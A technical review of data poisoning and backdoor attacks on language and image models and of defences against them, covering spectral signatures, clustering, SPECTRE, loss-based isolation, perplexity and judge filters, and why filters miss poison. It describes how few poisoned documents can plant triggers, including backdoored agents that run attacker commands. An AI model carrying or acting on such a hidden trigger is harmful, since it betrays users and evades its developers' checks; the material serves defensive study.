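# Defences against data poisoning and backdoors: removing poisoned data, smoothing abnormal activations and erasing hidden triggers

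## Poisoned data, hidden triggers and what a defender can see

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters samples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are exposed because they learn from enormous quantities of text, much of which developers collect from the public web, where anyone can post. Developers then train the models further on smaller collections of instructions and good answers, and companies that adopt them often train them again on their own material. An attacker who can add to or alter any of these collections may be able to change how the model behaves.

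The idea is older than language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first demonstration in a deep neural network to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in a classifier's training images. The classifier then misread signs that carried the sticker.

Some poisoned data lowers a model's overall performance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, give the example of label flipping, in which the attacker attaches wrong labels to training samples. Other poisoned data doesn't affect overall performance but biases what the model says about some subject, whoever asks. A developer who runs ordinary tests has a fair chance of noticing a drop in overall performance and some chance of noticing a bias.

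A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a topic. On every other input the model behaves as it should. Early triggers were odd strings of characters that a person skimming the data might spot. Fendley and colleagues distinguish these from triggers that work through meaning or form, such as a change in sentence structure, which contain no single suspicious word. The line between a backdoor and general bias is not always clear. For example, a backdoor triggered by "any question about politics" is close to a political bias. But the distinction matters for defence, because a test that doesn't include the trigger won't reveal the behaviour.

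### Why a model can learn a hidden rule and stay good at its job

Training adjusts a model's weights, the large set of numbers written θ below, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the model's outputs lie from the outputs in the training data. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the objective for a poisoned dataset with one term for clean samples and one for poisoned samples. As sums over the two sets, it reads:

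$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}}\ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x^{*},\,y_b)\,\in\, D_{\text{poison}}}\ell\big(f(x^{*};\theta),\,y_b\big)$$

Here x is an ordinary input and y its proper output, x* is an input that contains the trigger, and y_b is the output the attacker wants. The function f is the model, and ℓ is the loss on one sample. For a language model, ℓ adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired text. The training procedure lowers the total loss without distinguishing which samples belong to which sum.

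Suppose a training set has 10,000 clean samples and 100 poisoned ones, and the loss is 0.1 on a sample the model fits well and 5 on a sample it fits badly. A model that ignores the poison has a total loss of 10,000 × 0.1 on the clean samples plus 100 × 5 on the poisoned ones, or 1,500. A model that gives the attacker's output for every input has a total loss of 50,010. A model that gives the attacker's output only when the trigger is present, and the proper output otherwise, has a total loss of 1,010. Training therefore favours the model with the backdoor, which performs exactly as well on clean inputs as the model that ignores the poison.

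The clean samples help the attacker because training on them penalises a model that misbehaves all the time. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this with an experiment on agents (models that act by running commands or calling software tools), in which the benign training data kept the planted behaviour conditional on its trigger.

When poisoned samples have no trigger, the same kind of input appears in both the clean and the poisoned data with different answers, and no model can fit both. Under a logarithmic loss, the best compromise is to give the attacker's answer with a probability equal to its share of the samples for that input. Adding clean samples of that input lowers this probability. If a trigger separates the two sets, the loss does not force this compromise.

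### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers judge backdoors and defences against them by two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Utility is how well the model does its ordinary tasks, measured before and after a defence.

Suppose a researcher plants a backdoor in a model, then tests the model on 200 prompts that contain the trigger and 1,000 ordinary questions that do not. The planted behaviour appears on 184 of the triggered prompts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 92%. The model answers 710 of the ordinary questions correctly, a utility of 71%. After a defence is applied, the behaviour appears on 6 triggered prompts and the model answers 695 questions correctly. This is a good result, because the ASR has dropped to 3% while utility has fallen by only 1.5 points. A defence that brought the ASR to zero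 but left the model able to answer only 400 questions correctly would be a poor one.

Studies measure attack success rate (ASR) differently. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran each triggered prompt 32 times and counted a success if the behaviour appeared at least once, because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If a model misbehaves on one attempt in twenty, and the attempts are independent, its ASR is 5% for a single attempt and about 81% over 32 attempts (1 − 0.95³²). *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, also measured the false-trigger rate, or how often the planted behaviour appears on inputs with no trigger. An attacker wants this rate near zero, because misbehaviour without the trigger exposes the backdoor.

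Researchers can compute the ASR because they chose the trigger, but a defender facing a real attack does not know the trigger, or whether one exists, and can usually measure only utility. Utility is almost useless for detecting an attack. Hu and colleagues compared poisoned and unpoisoned models with 4 billion parameters (weights) on a set of standard benchmarks after the first stage of training. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned model 58.3%. Some of the backdoored models that Syros and colleagues built also beat the clean baseline, which would give users a reason to choose them.

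### How much poison an attack needs

For years researchers described poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and 0.1% of a very large corpus is more than anyone could plausibly plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption in the largest experiments at the time on poisoned pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. It trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research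 had found to use computing power efficiently. To separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

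The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about as well on the larger model as on the smaller one, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than twenty times smaller.

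Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model was trained on. They also tested fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned samples, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR). The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team could access only through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service.

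This roughly fits the loss above. Clean samples contain no trigger, so adding more of them does little to raise the loss of a model that follows the hidden rule.

Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the realistic instruction and safety training that follows, or plant complex behaviours such as harmful actions by an agent. Anthropic's summary of the work limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, and other attacks can need more. In *SilentCall*, 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model produced no working backdoor (an ASR of at least 90%) with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, even where those samples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues'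 work, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data. Near the threshold, success depended on the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss.

Hu and colleagues have since tested pretraining poison on agents. They poisoned corpora of 100 billion tokens and then put the models through clean post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of triggered prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string (both counted over 32 attempts). That 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues used, but the attack still succeeded on some prompts at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how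 the amount of poison needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour, but Hu and colleagues' results do show that poisoned pretraining data can make an agent take a harmful action.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) provides a counter-example. Researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 model on data meant to influence how it dealt with Catholicism, then counted how often it mentioned the subject. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, because the poisoned share was 40% in both. The dilution described earlier may explain this, since clean samples on similar prompts compete with a general tendency but not with a rule tied to a trigger. If so, a large clean corpus offers some protection against poison that biases a model everywhere, but very little against a backdoor.

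If a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned samples, a filter's value to a defender depends on how many it leaves behind. A filter that catches 99% of the poison leaves 10 of 1,000 poisoned samples, which may well be harmless, but 1,000 of 100,000, which may not be.

### How poison reaches a user

The oldest attack route is through the training data. The attacker plants samples, which an honest developer collects and trains on using an ordinary procedure. Attackers can reach pretraining data through the open web. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. Developers also buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker could try to infiltrate those firms, though Souly and colleagues note that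 researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less.

A second route is the downloaded checkpoint, a saved set of model weights that others can run. The attacker trains the model and publishes it, perhaps with an innocent-sounding claim that it is better at some task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned agent models on public hubs such as Hugging Face among the ways backdoors can spread. Syros and colleagues study such an attacker, who gives up all control once the checkpoint is public and waits for the trigger to appear in somebody's work. Their backdoors reached an ASR of up to 96.2%. They also point out that there is no established procedure for certifying a downloaded checkpoint as free of backdoors.

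Microsoft treats the danger as a problem of supply-chain security, which deals with tampering in components supplied by others. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026) discusses how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead a coding agent to remote code execution, in which an outsider's commands run on the user's machine. A backdoor in a chatbot could at worst produce bad text, but an agent with access to a terminal can delete files or install software.

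A checkpoint can carry a backdoor without any poisoned data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that another Microsoft team had implanted one by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. Advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look, but reliable detection required a comparison with the original weights. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". An attacker could make the edit through a compromised account or storage system, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads.

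The third route is the hosted model, which a provider runs on its own servers and customers reach over the internet. Customers are exposed to any backdoor that entered the model through its data or weights, and they can't inspect either. If the provider offers fine-tuning, a customer may also unknowingly upload poisoned data. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments show that fine-tuning on such data can introduce a backdoor.

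### Who is defending, and with what

A defender's options depend on what they can see and change. Much of the research assumes white-box access, which means the defender can read a model's weights and activations and compute gradients. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Gradients show how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. At the other extreme is API-only (application programming interface) access, which lets a customer only send inputs to a hosted model and read its outputs. Most real situations involve one of four kinds of defender.

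| Defender | Training data it can inspect | Weights and activations | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer training the model | All of it, in principle | Yes | Full control |
| Company that downloads a checkpoint | Usually only what it adds itself | Yes | Full control from that point on |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Only what it uploads | No | Only what the provider offers |
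| API-only customer | None | No | None |

The developer can inspect the training data only in principle, because nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens. The company with the checkpoint has every weight of the model but may not know what data it was trained on. Still, Souly and colleagues observe that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned samples first. The defender can then examine the data and the trained model, and adapt the search along the way.

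Defences against poisoning fall into three families. Filtering removes poisoned samples from the data before training. Activation smoothing changes the training process to damp the abnormal internal activations that a trigger would otherwise produce. Trigger erasure starts from a model that may already contain a backdoor and breaks the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, usually through further training. A developer can attempt all three. A company that downloads a trained checkpoint is too late to filter the original data, but it can still try to erase any backdoor the data planted. A customer with only API access cannot apply any of these defences directly.

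## How filters find and remove poisoned training data

With most filters, the defender gives every training sample a score that should be high for poison, drops the highest-scoring samples and trains on the rest. Some scores depend only on the sample's text. Others depend on activations, gradients or losses, so the defender has to train a model on the suspect data to compute them, then train a fresh model on the samples that remain.

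A filter's recall is the share of poisoned samples it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it removes by mistake. Judging a filter requires both numbers, because discarding a random half of the data gives a recall of 50% but also discards half of the clean samples.

### Spectral signatures

The best-known score comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which studied image classifiers, models that give each image one of a fixed set of labels. In a typical attack, the training set contains pictures of planes that carry a small mark and the label "bird". Because the mark is enough to predict the label, training makes the network respond strongly to it, and the activations of the marked planes end up some distance from those of real birds. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak to detect in the raw pixels.

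The method treats each label separately. Let h_i be the activation of the i-th sample with that label at a late layer, and h̄ the mean of these activations. The defender subtracts the mean from every activation and finds the direction v along which the results vary most, the top singular direction. A sample's score is its squared projection on v:

$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender then removes the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples, and retrains the model.

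Suppose there are ten samples, and each activation has only two numbers. Eight clean samples lie around the origin, two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two poisoned samples lie at (6, 0). The mean is (1.2, 0). The centred points vary most along the horizontal axis, so v is that axis and only the horizontal coordinate affects the score. Each poisoned sample scores (6 − 1.2)² = 23.04. The two clean samples at (−1, 0) have the next highest score, (−1 − 1.2)² = 4.84. A defender who expects two poisoned samples removes three, in this case both poisoned samples and one clean one. Recall is 100%, and the false positive rate is one in eight, or 12.5%.

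The method works when the two groups lie far enough apart. Suppose a fraction ε of the samples is poisoned, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups almost completely if the distance between their means satisfies

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

In the example, the clean points have a variance of 0.5 in each direction and a fifth of all points are poisoned, so the required squared distance between the means is 15. The actual squared distance is 36. The condition is much harder to meet when poison is rarer, with the means having to lie about 11 standard deviations apart at a poisoning rate of 5% and about 77 at 0.1%. A filter may still succeed when the condition fails. The condition depends on the poisoning rate ε because a few poisoned samples add little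 to the total variance, so the direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to them.

The method did well on the image benchmarks of the time. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. The filter removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 settings in their main results. In the worst setting, 57 of 250 survived, but the attack success rate (ASR) still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter is wasteful, however, because a defender who doesn't know which label the attacker chose must remove 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, to catch 250 poisoned ones.

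How well the filter worked depended on the kind of attack. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the same filter on poisoned images that had neither a wrong label nor a visible trigger. The filter flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine.

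### Clustering and whitening

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, sorted the activations into two groups instead of ranking them along one direction. They reasoned that a network uses different features to label a real bird and a marked plane as "bird": the bird's own features in the first case, and the plane's features plus the mark in the second. Their method takes the activations of the last hidden layer, separates them by label and compresses each to ten numbers. It then splits each label's activations into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters.

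K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs another way to tell if a class is poisoned. One way is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while in most poisoned classes the smaller cluster's share of the samples matched the share of poison. A more reliable check is to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and let it classify the samples left out. The model mostly gives genuine samples the label they already have, but it classifies marked planes as planes. Chen and colleagues divided the number of samples that kept their label by the number that received the most common other label. The ratio was at least 3.5 for clean clusters and at most 0.13 for poisoned ones. This check requires another training run, but the defender doesn't have to guess how much poison there is.

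*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness in spectral signatures: clean activations often vary more in some other direction than in the one that separates the poison. If the four clean points on the vertical axis in the example above move from a height of 1 or −1 to 10 or −10, and nothing else changes, the vertical axis has the greatest variance. Those four points then score 100 and the poisoned points score 0, so the filter removes three clean samples and no poison.

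Whitening fixes this by rescaling the data so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the altered example, the clean points have a variance of 0.5 horizontally and 50 vertically. Dividing each coordinate by the clean points' standard deviation in that direction puts every clean point 1.41 from the centre and the poisoned points 8.49 away, so the poison stands out again.

In practice the defender does not know which samples are clean, and the poisoned ones distort ordinary estimates of the clean samples' variance. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which a small share of bad points cannot shift far. In one test with 125 poisoned images, whitening with the robust estimate caught 124, while whitening with the ordinary estimate caught none. The number of samples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions per activation,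 5,000 images per label are far too few, so SPECTRE first projects the activations onto a smaller set of directions.

SPECTRE also changes the score. The squared projection uses a single direction, which fails when the poison leaves a strong trace spread over several directions, as happens with many poisoned samples and few triggers. The squared length of the whole vector counts every direction equally, so it can bury a weak signal confined to a few of them. Hayase and colleagues used a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

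$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right)$$

Here h̃_i is the whitened activation and Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened activations, including the poisoned ones. With α = 0 the score is the average squared length, and as α grows it gives more weight to the directions of greatest variance. The researchers set α to 4. In a test with 500 poisoned images and one trigger, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while scoring with α = 4 left none.

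The table gives the ASR after retraining in some of their CIFAR-10 tests. The version of clustering they tested had an unfair advantage because the researchers specified which cluster to remove images from.

| Poisoned images | Triggers | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
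| 125 | 1 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 3 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters made the attack stronger because they removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with 250 images, so the outcome depends on the trigger as well as the amount of poison. SPECTRE did far better throughout, but it still needs an estimate of how many samples are poisoned.

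### How fast a model learns the poison

A model can also learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones, because a rule such as "this mark means bird" is much simpler than the rules it needs to recognise a bird. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and followed the loss during training. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images in every case, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data).

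Dropping the samples with the lowest loss is not enough. Some poisoned images still have a high loss early on, and some attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Later in training, many clean images have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore widened the gap. In the first stage of training, their method minimises the average of

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$$

where ℓ is the loss on a sample and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. Above the threshold this is the ordinary loss. Below it the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples tend to hover around the threshold, while the model learns poisoned samples so fast that their loss falls through it. At the end of this stage, the defender isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.

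The second stage uses these samples to unlearn the backdoor. The model trains normally on the other 99%, but on the isolated samples the training step runs in reverse and raises the loss, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. A few hundred examples can be enough to break this link, so the defender doesn't have to find all the poison. Li and colleagues reported that isolating 1% of the training data worked even when half of the training data was poisoned. Against ten attacks, their models were almost as accurate as models trained on clean data, and the ASR was close to chance.

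Isolating suspect images and making the model unlearn them only works if enough of the data is poisoned. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, the 500 that the defender isolates may all be poisoned. If only 50 are poisoned, at least 450 of the isolated images are clean, and the model unlearns those as well.

### Why these scores transfer poorly to open-ended text

All four methods were designed for labelled data. Labels divide the training set into groups, such as all the images labelled "bird". Within each group, the clean samples resemble one another and the poisoned samples are a minority with something in common. A chatbot's training data has no such groups, because nearly every answer is different. A defender can treat the whole dataset as one group, but the differences between recipes, poems and computer code may then be far larger than the difference a trigger makes. The altered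 example had this problem, because the clean data varied most in a direction that did not separate it from the poison.

Other filtering steps also don't transfer directly to language models. The reclassification check in activation clustering needs a second class label to which poisoned samples can return, and generated text has no class labels. A classifier makes one decision per input, but a language model computes activations for every token at every layer, so the defender has to choose which tokens to use. Averaging over a long answer can dilute the effect of a short trigger.

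The attacker's goal may also be less uniform. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete tasks, such as producing a specific label or word, from what they call meta-tasks, where the output must meet some condition, such as containing an insult. Because thousands of different answers can contain an insult, the samples used to train this behaviour may have no words in common, and their activations may not form a tight cluster.

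The older scores can still be used when a language task has labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied spectral signatures one label at a time to models of computer code. The attacks it studied reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% with 1% of the training data poisoned.

Filtering by learning speed can work poorly on a pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested such a filter on Llama-7B, an open language model, fine-tuned for six epochs on 10,000 samples. Of these, 1% taught the model to refuse requests the attacker had chosen. Unlike Anti-Backdoor Learning, the filter assumed that models learn ordinary tasks sooner than poison, so that poisoned samples have a high loss. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about the same as dropping half at random.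 The other 52% was in the low-loss half, so dropping that half instead would hardly have helped. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned how to refuse, so the poisoned samples were not unusually hard for it.

### Filters that read the text

Other filters examine the text itself and need no labels. The most common measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

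where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading those before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An out-of-place word raises the perplexity of a sentence, so a defender can drop samples above some threshold.

Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *BhashaGuard*, tested this on classifiers of Hindi text with a poisoning rate of 10%. The trigger was either a rare word or a short, natural sentence. To make the attack hard to detect, they rejected any insertion that raised a sentence's perplexity by more than 2.5. They set the filter's threshold at the 95th percentile of perplexity on trusted clean text, which fixes the false positive rate at about 5%. With the best scoring model for each attack, the average ASR fell from 53% to 23% for the rare word and from 62% to 26%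 for the sentence. With GPT-2, an older language model, the ASR for the sentence fell only to 42%. They don't report the share of poison caught, but clearly enough remained to keep the backdoor partly working.

Developers clean up web text with quality classifiers, which are models that rate how well written or useful a text is. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned pretraining data so that a dataset's owner could find out whether somebody had trained a model on it. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough for this in models with between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters. An optimisation procedure wrote the poisoned samples, which were strings of unrelated words, and a quality classifier from Nvidia rated every one as low quality.

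Bouaziz and colleagues also proposed a perplexity filter. Measured with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the poisoned samples had an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2. These figures are surprisingly low for scrambled text and may be logarithms, in which case the average would correspond to a perplexity of about 5,400. The researchers give no false positive rate for either filter and no perplexity for clean text, so the amount of good data a developer would lose is unknown. They also did not try to disguise the poison. Their result shows that ordinary data cleaning can stop crude poison at a very low poisoning rate, but it provides little evidence about fluent poison.

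Defenders can also find a trigger that is a fixed string by looking for large differences between how often each word appears in a suspicious group of samples and in the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues did something similar in an early experiment on film reviews. They added an invented signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative, until 10% of the negative class was poisoned. Clustering separated the poisoned reviews perfectly, and a summary of the main words in each cluster put the signature at the top of the smaller one, which contained 479 reviews. The words "good" and "fun" were also prominent there, which is odd for negative reviews. Unlike a perplexity score, comparing word frequencies gives defenders the trigger itself, which helps them check the model afterwards. But it won't find a trigger that is a topic or a style.

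The most flexible filter is a language model that reads and judges each sample. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested one on pairs of instructions and responses, some of which an attacker had written to make the fine-tuned model leak proprietary data. The filter rated each pair on whether it suited the task, answered the instruction, was safe, protected confidential information and respected the model's safeguards. The filter caught 4.1% of the poison. The paper also tested three methods for detecting unusual text, running each separately on the instructions, the responses and the pairs. Five of these nine tests found no poison, and the best found 40%.

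The poisoned pairs were fluent, relevant and harmless when read individually, so the judge had little reason to flag them. A language model that checks one sample at a time cannot detect a pattern that exists only across many samples. Rewriting the data does not reliably remove the poison either. In *Phantom Transfer*, the poison survived even when another model paraphrased every sample.

### Newer scores and the price of false positives

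Some recent papers report much better results. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for data that combines images and text. The filter ranks the samples by different features and looks for agreement between the rankings. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average, and never less than 90%. It wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean data on average, but 16.2% on one attack. The best of the three filters it was compared with caught 46.9% of the poison and wrongly removed 23.0% of the clean data.

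Whether a false positive rate of 5.4% is acceptable depends on what the defender does with the flagged samples. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 samples, 250 of them poisoned. A filter with these average rates would catch 246 poisoned samples and leave 4, which is probably too few to plant a backdoor. It would also flag about 5,400 clean samples. A developer who deletes everything flagged loses about a twentieth of the data. But anyone who wants to know whether an attack took place has to find the poisoned samples in a flagged set that is 96% clean.

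Often a dataset contains no poison, so every sample a filter removes is a mistake. *GradSentry* (2026), which scores fine-tuning samples by the gradients they produce, is one of the few studies to test this case. Its filter kept most of the data in clean datasets, while two earlier filters, CUBE and GraCeFul, removed considerably more from several of them. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE always remove clean samples from such datasets, because they remove a set number of samples whether or not any are poisoned.

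The number of documents to remove is especially hard to set for pretraining data. In the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor through a corpus of 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, and if the others were of similar length, the corpus held about 155 million documents. Under the 1.5 rule, a filter would drop only 375 of them. To catch all 250 poisoned documents within that limit, it would need a false positive rate below one in a million. A filter with a false positive rate of 5.4% would discard more than 8 million clean documents. A developer with plenty of web text might accept that loss, but could not have people check all the discarded documents.

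## What filters miss, and how to limit poison without finding it

Even a good filter leaves some poison behind. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 95% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of the clean documents. The filter would miss about 12 poisoned documents and discard about 5 million clean ones. Someone who read 1,000 of the discarded documents at random would have about a 5% chance of finding a poisoned one.

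The 12 poisoned documents that get past the filter would probably do no harm, since even 100 were too few to plant a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expects the filter can add more. To get 250 past it, the attacker needs 5,000, which is still only 0.005% of the corpus. The filter makes the attack harder by requiring 20 times as many poisoned documents, but it doesn't rule the attack out.

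This arithmetic assumes that the filter catches 95% of any poison. *TraceGuard*, the image-text filter with similar average rates, was much less consistent. In tests that varied the share of poison from one attack, it missed every poisoned sample at all four tested rates below 5%, while removing 10% of the data. It caught 91% of the poison from another attack, but a model trained without the detected poison still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 79%, compared with 1.6% for a model trained without any of the poison.

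An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between sources. On datasets with no poison, *TraceGuard* removed 5% to 10% of the samples when they came from a single source, but 20% when they came from an equal mixture of four. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the samples from one source and 6% from another. Pretraining corpora mix far more sources, so a filter could remove much of one kind of text while its overall false positive rate looked acceptable.

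### Poison that leaves little trace

Filters need poison to differ from clean data in some measurable way. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves that in a simplified setting one such difference can vanish while the attack keeps working. The setting is kernel ridge regression, which serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. It predicts a number for a new input x by comparing x with every training sample:

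$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here k is the similarity between two inputs, which decreases with distance at a rate set by ℓ. Training fits the weights α_i to the data, with a penalty that keeps them small.

Suppose an attacker adds m almost identical samples with the label y_b. Let r be the distance between this cluster and a new input that contains the trigger. The poison then shifts the prediction for that input by

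$$\Delta f=e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\;y_b\;\frac{m}{c+m}$$

where c is a constant that grows with the penalty. The poison also affects the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. It adds a spike of high curvature in one direction, with a height of

$$\Lambda=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

If r stays the same and the shift doubles, the spike becomes four times as high. A defender can detect the spike once it stands out from the curvature that clean data produce. But the spike also depends on r. With ℓ = 1, y_b = 1, c = 10 and m = 90, reducing r from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the shift from 0.79 to 0.90 but lowers the spike from 0.16 to 0.002, a factor of almost 80. This happens because the spike measures the slope of the prediction, which levels off where the poison's influence is greatest.

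Image classifiers seem to create this closeness during training by pulling everything that carries the trigger towards the clean samples of the attacker's target class. Granziol measured this in a model trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. The average activations of the nine other classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the average of the target class. With the trigger added, the distances fell to between 1.1 and 1.8. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, the attack also began to work at poisoning rates too low for the trigger to show up in the curvature.

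The proof refutes the general assumption that poison strong enough to work must also be detectable, but it applies only loosely to language models. It assumes that the poisoned samples are nearly identical, that they dominate the prediction whenever the trigger is present, and that the measure of similarity is fixed in advance. A language model learns its own measure of similarity, chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and may be trained on poison in many different wordings. Granziol's experiments used only small image datasets. The result also concerns only curvature, so a filter that examines the text or compares activations might still find the same poison.

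*Phantom Transfer* reports experiments on language models in which none of 11 data-level defences, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE, reliably stopped an attack on fine-tuning data.

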